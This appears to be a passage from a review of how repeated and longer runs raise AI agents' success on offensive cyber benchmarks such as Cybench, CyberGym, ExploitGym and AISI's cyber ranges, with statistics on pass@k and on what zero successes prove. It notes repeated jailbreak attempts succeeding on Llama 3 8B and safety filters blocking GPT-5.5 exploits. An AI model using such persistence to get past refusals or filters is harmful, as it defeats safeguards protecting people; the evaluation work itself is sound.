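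The argument also holds for distributions other than the beta. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, coverage follows a power law with exponent b at large k if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). If all targets have the same p, or if none has a p below some positive minimum, the average improves exponentially. They saw something like this with the chatbot Llama 3 8B, which complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. No group of requests was very resistant, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law.

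The power law therefore depends on the mix of targets as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmarks tend to have a mix that produces one because their designers want problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a neat curve than a messy one. Both explanations are conjectures, but they are a reason to doubt that a list of real programs would give the same exponent as a benchmark, or even a power law.

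### When runs share their mistakes

The formula assumes that runs on a given target are independent. Runs of the same model share weights and often misconceptions, but these do not by themselves make the runs dependent. If a model tends to misunderstand a certain kind of flaw, its chance of success per run, p, will be low on targets with that flaw, and fresh runs can still be independent at that low p.

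Outside security, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)* reports on rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. With the average error on each question removed, repeated answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated (coefficients between −0.010 and +0.032). But asking again did not remove that average error. This is only an analogy for exploitation, because averaging relies on errors cancelling out, whereas an attacker needs just one success.

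The formula fails if p depends on a factor that all the runs share and the tester has averaged p over that factor. Suppose an operator has two prompts for the same target. One gives p = 0.2 and the other gives p = 0, perhaps because it points the agent to the wrong part of the program, but the operator doesn't know which is which. The average p is 0.1, and twenty independent runs at this rate would have an 88% chance of at least one success. If the operator picks one prompt at random and uses it for all twenty runs, the chance is only 49%. Using each prompt ten times raises it to 89%. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, all the runs for a given model and benchmark used the same prompt format and settings and differed only through random sampling. They expect deliberate variation to do better.

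Shared conditions outside the prompt have the same effect, as with the server errors that cut short many of Erdem's Claude runs.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of changing the model. In the estimation experiment, the average errors of two models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that errors are more alike for models with the same developer or base architecture, and for more accurate models. The estimation experiment found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs, so how much an operator gains by switching to another developer is uncertain. Neither result comes from attacks on software.

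Changing the form of the task can also make attempts less likely to share a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages (2026)* tests models that turn a description of a program into a formal specification. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they contained the same mistake 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. Using two different languages reduced the first rate by about an eighth, to 21.9%, and the second by nearly half, to 5.7%.

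*UpSkill (2026)* suggests a rough correction for dependent runs. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two runs, then k runs are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a hundred runs are worth about nine, and no number of runs is worth more than ten. The paper itself calls the formula crude, and it can mislead. In the set of ten targets above, two runs on a randomly chosen target have a correlation of about 0.29, simply because some targets are easier than others. The formula then values a hundred runs at 3.4 independent ones, which implies a success rate of 0.65 at the average p of 0.265. The true figure is 0.80. Statisticians designed this correction for the precision of an average, and the chance of at least one success is a different quantity.

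### Beyond the tested number of runs

The usual way to predict the success rate at a thousand runs per target from only ten is to compute pass@k for every k up to ten, fit a straight line to the points on logarithmic axes, and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out several faults in this method. All the points come from the same runs, so ten points contain much less information than ten separate measurements. The points also differ in precision, which an ordinary line fit ignores. Even if a power law eventually holds, it may not be visible at small k.

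To see how large the last error can be, suppose that the unsolved share after k runs is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term represents targets that fall fairly quickly, and the second a minority of hard targets. The unsolved share is 100% at k = 1 and 17% at k = 10. A straight line through these two values on log-log axes predicts that 0.5% will remain after a thousand runs. The true figure is 5.1%, about ten times as much, because almost all the targets left by then are hard ones.

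The Pythia results may contain a real case of this. When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of k, models of the same family seemed to follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted sideways, as if a better model needed fewer runs by a constant factor. A sideways shift alone would change a in the fitted formula but not b. Yet in the fits by Schaeffer and colleagues, b rises from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. Perhaps the true curve isn't quite a power law and the weak models had reached only its early part. If so, a forecast from the early part would be too pessimistic, unlike the forecast in the previous paragraph, which was too optimistic.

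Kazdan and colleagues propose fitting the distribution of p instead of the curve. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely, then calculate pass@k from the resulting beta distribution. They also use more of the budget on the hardest problems, because the success rate at large k depends almost entirely on problems with p near zero. Whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 makes little difference at large k. They compared the forecasts with 10,000 separate runs per problem, and their method did as well as or better than the alternatives for every model, budget and k they tested.

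This is probably the best method available, but it assumes fresh runs with a fixed p strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't apply to retries within a run, or to new runs that learn from earlier failures. It also has no floor on the failure rate, so it predicts that every target is eventually exploited. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the ten targets above predicts a success rate of 0.93 after a hundred runs and 0.99 after a thousand, but the true rate is 0.80 in both cases. A tester with more data on the same ten targets would see the floor, but one with only a few runs on each would probably miss it.

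Security tests have usually included few repeated runs. In a table of earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues compiled in 2025, the largest number was 30. After 30 failures on a target, p could easily be 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, since each rate would produce 30 straight failures at least 74% of the time. An attacker who made a thousand runs would then have a nearly 100%, 63% or 10% chance of success, respectively.

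## What repeated runs have achieved in security tests

Agents solve more security tasks with repeated runs than with a single run, but each additional run adds less. The best evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks and from reproducing known flaws. There is much less evidence for exploiting real software, where the largest benchmark ran each task only once.

### Twelve runs per task

In 2025, Wei and colleagues measured the effect of repeated runs on three sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 tasks from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 tasks from four other competitions. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open programming model from 2024, and a run succeeded if the agent submitted the correct flag. The researchers ran the agent 12 times on each task, calculated pass@k for k from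 1 to 10, and varied the limit on each run from 10 to 30 rounds.

On all three sets, pass@k rose with the number of runs and the number of rounds, but the gains shrank as each increased. Extra rounds often helped little because the agent kept issuing the same command.

Wei and colleagues measured the cost of the improvement only on InterCode CTF. They removed 10 of its 100 tasks that no agent of this kind could solve, because the tasks relied on competition servers, required reading an image or lacked necessary files. They used 54 of the remaining tasks for development and tested the agent on the other 36. One run of up to 20 rounds solved 58% of the test tasks on average. With eight hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, the best method raised the success rate to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The computing cost less than $36, or under a dollar per task.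 Eight GPU-hours allow up to 33 runs of 20 rounds, partly because an attacker can skip tasks that the agent has already solved.

The published 95% confidence intervals understate the uncertainty. Wei and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing 12 runs at random, with replacement, from the 12 real runs on each task. If all 12 real runs failed, every draw contains only failures, so the calculation puts the agent's chance of solving that task at exactly zero. The intervals also don't account for the choice of tasks. That is reasonable when comparing two methods on the same 36 tasks, but another 36 tasks could give a different success rate.

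These results date from 2025, and newer models do much better on these tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives single-run success rates on 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.89, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 1.00, which more runs can't improve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but that ExploitBench and ExploitGym still show large gaps between models.

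### Learning from failed runs

Wei and colleagues compared plain resampling, where every run starts from the same prompt, with their method of revising the prompt after each failure. The model reads the record of the failed run and its own earlier advice, then names one thing to stop doing and one to three things to try. It must also keep whatever was useful in the earlier advice. The revision takes only one extra model call per run.

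Revising the prompt solved more tasks than plain resampling with the same number of runs. It also solved more within the fixed budget of 8 GPU-hours, although that allowed at most 15 such runs, compared with 33 plain ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to more efficient search. An agent that knows what failed can try something else in the next run, so its chance of success, p, may rise after a failure, whereas under plain resampling p stays the same.

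Part of the gain may come from the variety of the revised prompts rather than from lessons learned in earlier runs. A comparison with random changes to the prompt would separate the two effects. Revision could also make the next run worse on some tasks, by advising the agent to drop an approach that was right and failed only because of a slip. Still, the result is a good reason to treat pass@k from plain resampling as an underestimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve on a target that can be reset.

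Wei and colleagues also trained the model on its own successes. They ran the agent once on each of the 54 development tasks, kept the 33 successful runs, and split them into 181 examples of a prompt and a good response. After five passes through these examples, the model outperformed the original on the test tasks at every k. After ten passes, its pass@1 was higher on the development tasks, but at larger k its pass@k was lower on both the development and test tasks than with less training.

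The reason is a loss of variety. Training on a few successful runs makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches in them. This helps on tasks where those approaches work and hurts on tasks that only an unusual idea would solve. Suppose training changes the per-run success rates on two tasks as follows:

| | Task A | Task B | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
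| After training | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The trained model does better than the untrained one when each gets one attempt, but much worse when each gets ten. The untrained model would almost certainly solve task A within ten runs, so raising the success rate there adds almost nothing, while the success rate on task B falls nearly to zero.

Self-training also takes a lot of compute. It used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, leaving enough for at most three more runs per task. Self-training makes more sense when an attacker will get only one attempt at the real target and can practise on similar ones first. The same applies to a method in which the model redesigned its own workflow (the order in which it plans, reasons and uses tools). This raised pass@1, but scores varied a lot between designs. Wei and colleagues plotted the best score so far, which tends to exaggerate the improvement because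 it favours designs that were lucky in testing.

### From one run to thirty on real flaws

The next table compares results from later tests and from the original CyberGym study. A dash means that the source gives no exact figure.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Limit per run | Verifier | One run | Several runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | CTF | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | Flag | – | 35.9% (k = 10) |
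| Cybench | CTF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Flag | – | 76.5% (k = 10), over 80% (k = 30) |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a flaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 steps | Crash before the patch only | 17.9% | – |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2, removed for k = 30 | Crash before the patch only | 28.9% | 66.7% (k = 30) |
| CyberGym | Trigger a different flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $2, removed for k = 30 | Crash after the patch | 5% | Over 33% (k = 30) |
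| CyberGym-E2E | Find a flaw | GPT-5.2-Codex | $10 and 90 minutes | Crash | 30.2% | – |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a flaw | GPT-5.5 | Two hours | Flag and judge | 13.4% | – |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a flaw | Claude Mythos Preview | Two hours | Flag and judge | 17.5% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than twice as many of CyberGym's reproduction tasks with thirty runs as with one, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) and *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. It still failed about a third of the tasks in all thirty attempts, and the number of such tasks can't be determined from a single run.

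When Anthropic moved from one run to thirty, it also removed the cost limit of $2 per run. The limit probably mattered less than the number of runs, because without it the average run cost $1.53, or about $45 for thirty runs on one task, and successful runs averaged only $0.81. Some long runs may still have succeeded only because they could cost more than $2.

Anthropic's figure for new vulnerabilities, which rose from 5% of cases to over 33% of projects, should be read more cautiously. CyberGym counts a flaw as new if the agent's input crashes the patched version of the program, since the crash must come from a flaw other than the one described. That flaw may already be known or have since been fixed. In the original CyberGym study, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed a patched version. Only 35 of them also crashed the latest version, and these triggered nine previously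 unknown flaws. A higher score also doesn't always indicate a more capable model. Over thirty runs, newer Claude models triggered flaws other than the one described less often than older models did, which Anthropic attributes to their greater success at finding the flaw they had been told to reproduce.

The system card also reports a "pass@120" for CyberGym. This combines thirty runs from each of four Claude models, so it doesn't show what 120 runs by any one model would achieve.

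Using a newer model can improve results more than many additional runs. On Cybench, Sonnet 4.5 did better in one attempt than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, did in ten. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview reached a pass@1 of 83% according to *Section 3*, while Sonnet 4.5 needed thirty runs to reach 66.7%. These comparisons aren't exact, since harnesses and budgets differ between tests. Sonnet 4 scored higher in Anthropic's tests than in the original study, which Anthropic attributes to a better harness and looser token limits.

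### Exploitation benchmarks with a single run

In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and has to turn it into an attack that runs code without permission. Wang and colleagues tested 898 such tasks with one run each and note that more attempts might raise the success rates. A run counted as a success only if the agent captured the flag and an AI judge confirmed that it had used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

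One run on each of 898 tasks gives a fairly precise pass@1 but no information about how pass@k would grow. Mythos Preview's 17.5% could mean that it always solves 17.5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so ten runs would add nothing. It could also mean that every task has a 17.5% chance of being solved on each run, so ten runs would solve 85% of them. The truth must lie somewhere between, and even one more run per task would narrow it down, because the agent would solve 17.5% of the tasks both times in the first case and only 3% in the second.

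In tests by Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the weaker models together solved 190 tasks in two-hour runs, against 157 for Mythos Preview alone. Additional runs of two Claude models with a six-hour limit raise the total to 239. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that models use different strategies and could complement each other.

Similarly, in the original CyberGym study, four agents with the same model but different harnesses together reproduced 18.4% of the flaws, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. Eleven models in the same harness together reproduced 27.2%, compared with 17.9% for the best one alone.

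Neither study shows that variety caused these gains. The combined results include more attempts, and more attempts by a single agent would also have helped. In Brown and colleagues' experiments on software bugs, running the same agent five times nearly doubled its score. Measuring the value of a second model would require comparing one run by each of two models with two runs by the better one.

Single runs also make ExploitGym's test of standard defences harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues switched the defences off for the main test, then switched them on and repeated only the tasks that an agent had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The defences surely explain much of this, but an agent with a 50% chance of solving a task would fail the repetition half the time even without them. Repeating the solved tasks with the defences still off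 would show how much of the fall was due to chance. The agents also did not retry tasks they had failed in the main test, so the counts with defences may be too low.

Other exploitation benchmarks show only part of the effect of repeated runs. For ExploitBench, Anthropic reports the highest level of control that each model reached in three runs on 41 flaws, along with an average over all the runs. The highest level is a graded version of pass@3 and cannot fall with more runs, while the average estimates the result of a single run. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), agents work from compiled programs without source code and can call the model up to about 1,000 times per run. OpenAI's Codex exploited the target flaw in 20% of tasks, Claude in 6% and Kimi in none, although the agents triggered the flaw in most tasks.

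*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is harder to compare with other results because the agent has to both find a flaw and repair it. GPT-5.2-Codex produced a crash in 30.2% of the tasks, but it completed every stage and repaired the flaw the benchmark's designers had in mind in only 6.5%. The 30.2% is not comparable with CyberGym's scores because it includes crashes from any flaw, while CyberGym requires the agent to reproduce a particular one.

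### How many runs evaluators choose

Wei and colleagues compiled the number of runs in earlier evaluations, which ranged from one to thirty. An evaluation with more runs is more likely to record a rare success. The last column shows the chance of at least one success on a task with a success probability of 0.05 per run.

| Evaluation | k | Chance of noticing p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, original study | 3 | 14% |
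| NYU CTF, original study | 5 | 23% |
| UK and US AI safety institutes, OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 12 | 46% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 79% |

The same agent could therefore appear unable to solve a task in one report and able to solve it in another. OpenAI's pass@12 is also less certain than it appears, because the company calculated it from 16 runs, and a single success in those runs raises a task's pass@12 from zero to 0.75.

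More recent tests use a similar range of run counts. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports three runs per configuration on only ten CyberGym tasks, and cites the cost of running more. *Section 3* describes a test on Firefox 147 with five runs on each of 50 types of crash. The UK AI Security Institute made ten attempts on each of its cyber ranges. According to the news site CyberScoop, Mythos Preview completed one of these ranges in six of the ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Two agents that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

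Cost explains much of the variation in the number of runs. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task on ExploitGym, so one run on all 898 tasks cost about $31,000, and ten would have cost about $310,000. With Sonnet 4.5, thirty runs on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks would cost about $69,000. Many runs are more affordable on older exploitation benchmarks such as Cybench, CVE-Bench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each, but with so few tasks, each one changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

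Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of runs and rounds until the results stop improving, and publishing evidence of the plateau. This is better than fixing the number of runs in advance, though results can appear to level off when the easy tasks have been solved and the remaining ones need hundreds of runs. With a limited budget, it makes sense to spend most of the runs on the hardest tasks, as Kazdan and colleagues do.

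### What no success in n runs shows

If an agent fails all n runs on a task, its per-run success rate may still be well above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance that n independent runs all fail drops to 5%, since any higher p would make such a result even less likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

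| Failed runs, no success | 3/n | Exact upper bound on p | Chance that 30 more runs succeed at least once, if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% | about 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% | about 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | about 100% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 9% |

The shortcut is useless for three runs and gives a slightly high bound for ten, but it is good enough from about thirty. The bound is the highest plausible value of p, and the true value may be far lower or zero. A tester who wants to rule out an attack still has to take the bound seriously, because if p were that high, an attacker with as many runs as the tester would have a 95% chance of success.

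The same calculation gives the number of runs a tester needs to claim, with 95% confidence, that an attacker making m runs has at most a 10% chance of success. The tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) × m runs, all of them failures, or about 28 times as many as the attacker would make. For an attacker with thirty runs, this means 853 failures in a row on that one target, far more than in any of the evaluations above.

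Failures on several tasks can be combined, but the result applies only to the average p across those tasks. The Sonnet 4.5 card describes five simulated networks on which no model obtained any of the important data, with five runs per model on each. Five failures on a single network are consistent with a p of up to 45%. One model's 25 failures together put its average p across the five networks below about 11%. Anthropic said these failures indicated a critical gap in the model's ability to conduct attacks largely on its own. That conclusion is reasonable for a typical run, but much less secure for an attacker who can make fifty attempts. Combining tasks also requires some independence between them. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* points out that tasks from the same project or with related defects are not independent observations.

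A large n doesn't help if something other than the agent's ability caused the failures. Some flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, and Wang and colleagues don't have a known solution for every task. GPT-5.4 also refused 36 of the tasks on safety grounds, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unexploitable. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5. The resulting success rate of zero reflects the filters and gives almost no information about the ability of GPT-5.5, which solved 120 tasks without them.

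*CyberBinGym* partly separates impossible tasks from hard ones by focusing its analysis of failures on the 22 tasks that at least one agent exploited, and which are therefore known to be possible. The upper bound that a tester calculates after seeing no successes also holds only for fresh runs with the same prompt, harness and budget. It does not limit the success rate of an attacker who revises the prompt after every failure.

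## Longer runs against more runs

An operator with a fixed amount of compute can put all of it into one long run (serial scaling) or divide it among several short ones (parallel scaling). In a long run, the agent can build on what it has learned, but it may also be stuck with an early mistake. A new run starts without that knowledge or that mistake. Short runs also finish sooner, because the operator can run them at the same time.

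### Four ways to split a budget

Suppose an agent solves 10% of a set of tasks with some base number of tokens, and each doubling of the token budget adds 5 percentage points. One run of eight times the base length (three doublings) then solves 25% of the tasks. Eight runs of the base length use the same number of tokens. If every task has a 10% chance of being solved in each run (p = 0.1), the eight runs together solve 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, of the tasks. If the agent instead always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the eight runs solve only 10%.

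Real task sets fall between these extremes. The "mixed" column below assumes that p follows a beta distribution with α + β = 1 across tasks, which makes most tasks either very easy or nearly impossible.

| Runs | Length of each run | Success of one run | All runs, every task equally hard | All runs, mixed tasks | All runs, tasks always or never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 10% | 57% | 24% | 10% |
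| 4 | 2 | 15% | 48% | 28% | 15% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With mixed tasks, two or four runs of medium length do slightly better than either one long run or eight short ones.

The success rate of a single run rises with its length in the same way in all three cases, so an operator can't use that curve alone to decide how to split the budget between longer runs and more runs. The operator also needs to know how often a fresh run succeeds after a failed one. Doubling the length of the run solves 5 of every 90 tasks still unsolved at the base length, or 5.6%. A fresh run of the base length solves 10% of them if every task has a 10% chance of being solved in each run, and none of them if they are all impossible at that length.

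For a single target, let F(t) be the chance that a run succeeds within t tokens. One run of length kt succeeds with probability F(kt), and at least one of k runs of length t succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − F(t))^k. The two probabilities are equal if an agent that has failed so far is always as likely to succeed in its next thousand tokens as it was in its first thousand. Restarting is better if the agent becomes less likely to succeed as the run goes on, for instance because it is fixated on a wrong idea. Continuing is better if the agent becomes more likely to succeed, for instance because it has mapped the network and collected passwords. Some attacks take a minimum number of tokens, so no number of shorter runs will succeed at them.

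### How success rises with tokens per run

In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a joint finding with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that testers had assumed a larger budget would hardly change an agent's score, which was often true for older models. The two organisations ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular.

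Success in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget per run, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Because growth is logarithmic, each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. At 5 points per doubling, raising the success rate from 25% to 50% takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. But the runs were still fairly cheap. With the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

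The 8% figure is good evidence that a limit of 10 million tokens hides some of what agents can do, but weaker evidence that these tasks need long runs. If an agent could solve a task within 10 million tokens in one run out of ten, there would still be a 35% chance that ten runs would all pass that point without a success. The task would then seem to need a larger budget, when more short runs might also have solved it. AISI warns that it made too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

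AISI also writes that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. These figures are illustrative, not measured. They imply a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget, close to the slope in the worked example.

### Fitting a long run into a limited context

A run of this length needs context compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier history whenever it grows too long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of seven benchmarks, triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models it tested.

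A budget of 50 million tokens covers input as well as output, so the history counts again each time the harness resends it. If the history stayed close to 130,000 tokens throughout, the budget would run out after fewer than 400 steps.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides some evidence that compaction limits the value of long runs, although its tasks are programming contests, not attacks. It proves that making independent attempts and keeping only the best raises an agent's Elo rating (a score based on pairwise comparisons) in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. After the first few compactions, coding agents working in one long run improved no faster than this, while expert human contestants improved faster. An agent attacking a network may lose less to compaction, because it still controls the machines it has taken over even if the summary omits how it got in.

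### Cyber tasks at the token limit

McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, tested whether long runs help in other fields. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, and five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, with tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, with repairs to real software
- FrontierMath, with advanced mathematics problems
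- HealthBench, with medical conversations
- Humanity's Last Exam, with expert-level questions from many subjects

The limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. For security, the researchers reused AISI's data from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. They also used data from five models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. These results come from AISI's testing programme, so they don't independently confirm its earlier finding.

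How much a larger budget helped depended heavily on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points, and HealthBench scores rose just as little after a much larger increase. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the CTF tasks, and three of the five models run on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million.

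McFadyen and colleagues set a low threshold for "still improving". They compare the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit, and count a curve as rising if the gain is equivalent to at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. With 355 CTF runs per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough. The result therefore shows that no model had completely stopped gaining, but some may have been gaining very slowly.

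The two models that levelled off on The Last Ones may have done so for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. AISI had earlier reported that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but it had tested an older version of the model.

Newer models did better on the CTF tasks. According to the study's regressions, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a task of average difficulty in at least two runs. On tasks that a model could solve by this standard, the newest model's success rate per run was about 22 points higher. It also used only about a quarter as many tokens to reach a solution, or about 40% as many on the 27 tasks that every model could solve. A limit too small for an old model on a given task may therefore be large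 enough for a new one.

### Repeated submissions within a run

An agent can also use a long run to submit several answers. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, the agent was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was also told whether the answer was correct, and the run ended after a correct answer. The harness stopped a run if another model judged that at least three consecutive answers were equivalent.

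The table shows how many percentage points agents gained between their first submission and their last, counting a run as solved if any submission was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback clearly increased the final success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and, to a lesser extent, on SWE-Bench Pro. The study found no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. This is surprising for TerminalBench, where an agent can run programs and see their output. The agent may already learn most of what it needs from that output, so that being told its answer is wrong adds little.

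Agents made 90% of their gain by the third or fourth answer on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 answers on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench they needed five with feedback and 14 without. Most failed runs on those first three benchmarks ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. These runs had much of their token budget left, so a larger one wouldn't have helped.

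The gains without feedback are also hard to use in practice. The researchers counted a success even if an agent submitted a right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one, but a user who can't check the answers wouldn't know which to keep. When the researchers scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. This matters less to attackers, who can usually check their answers. AISI's agents always received feedback on the cyber tasks, so McFadyen and colleagues couldn't measure how much it helped there.

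### Ten short runs against one long run

McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel scaling by testing whether one run with each benchmark's full token limit did better than ten runs with a tenth of it each. For the short runs, they cut off the recorded long runs at the lower limit instead of making new ones, and then calculated pass@10.

| Benchmark | Total limit | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
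|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Ten short runs did better on every benchmark at the full limit. On the last three benchmarks, they did better only when the total budget was in the millions, because with less than that each short run ended before the agent had got far enough. These three are the closest to security tasks because their environment changes as the agent acts.

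The large gains on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam are less impressive than they seem, because the comparison holds the token allowance constant but not the compute the agents used. Fewer than 5% of the runs on these benchmarks used all their tokens. The rest ended earlier, with a correct answer or with the agent repeating itself. One long run therefore usually used far less than its limit, while ten short runs together could use several times as much as the long run.

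Another problem with HealthBench is that the model assigning the scores is noisy. The conversations have no single right answer, so the study counts a score above the overall median as a success. Pass@10 needs only one of ten scores to be that high, so upward errors count for more than downward ones. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise is symmetrical and cancels out, but this holds only for an average. The gain on FrontierMath is also uncertain, since it is a third of a task per model on a set of only twelve.

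Newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, and Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. With six models, these trends are only suggestive. They could partly reflect a ceiling, since a model that solves most tasks in its first run leaves little for the other nine to add. But a ceiling can't explain why short runs would do worse, so the extra length itself seems to have helped some of the newest models.

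The comparison did not include the cyber tasks, so the study does not show whether ten runs of 5 million tokens would solve more CTF tasks than one run of 50 million. The existing data should allow a partial answer, because AISI made five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each task. Cutting these off at 10 million tokens would give five short runs to compare with one long one.

Other studies don't settle the question. Wei and colleagues varied both the number and the length of runs in their CTF tests, but used a model from 2024 that often wasted the extra rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that the gains from independent runs level off quickly on twelve long tasks that include exploit development. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use,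 and found no consistent gain from either method. Longer interaction was unstable or made the results worse, and parallel runs often produced a right answer that the agent failed to recognise. This failure should matter much less for an attacker with a good verifier.

### The Last Ones

Cyber ranges provide the clearest case for long runs. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The news site The Decoder reports that the network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate parts of a network). The agent starts without login details and must get through the network to a protected database. The range has no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

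AISI measures both how many steps an agent completes and whether it reaches the end. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. According to The Decoder, in a later version of this chart the curves of older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while those of the newest models rise steeply after the first million tokens. For several of the older models, the part of the curve beyond 10 million tokens is based on only five runs.

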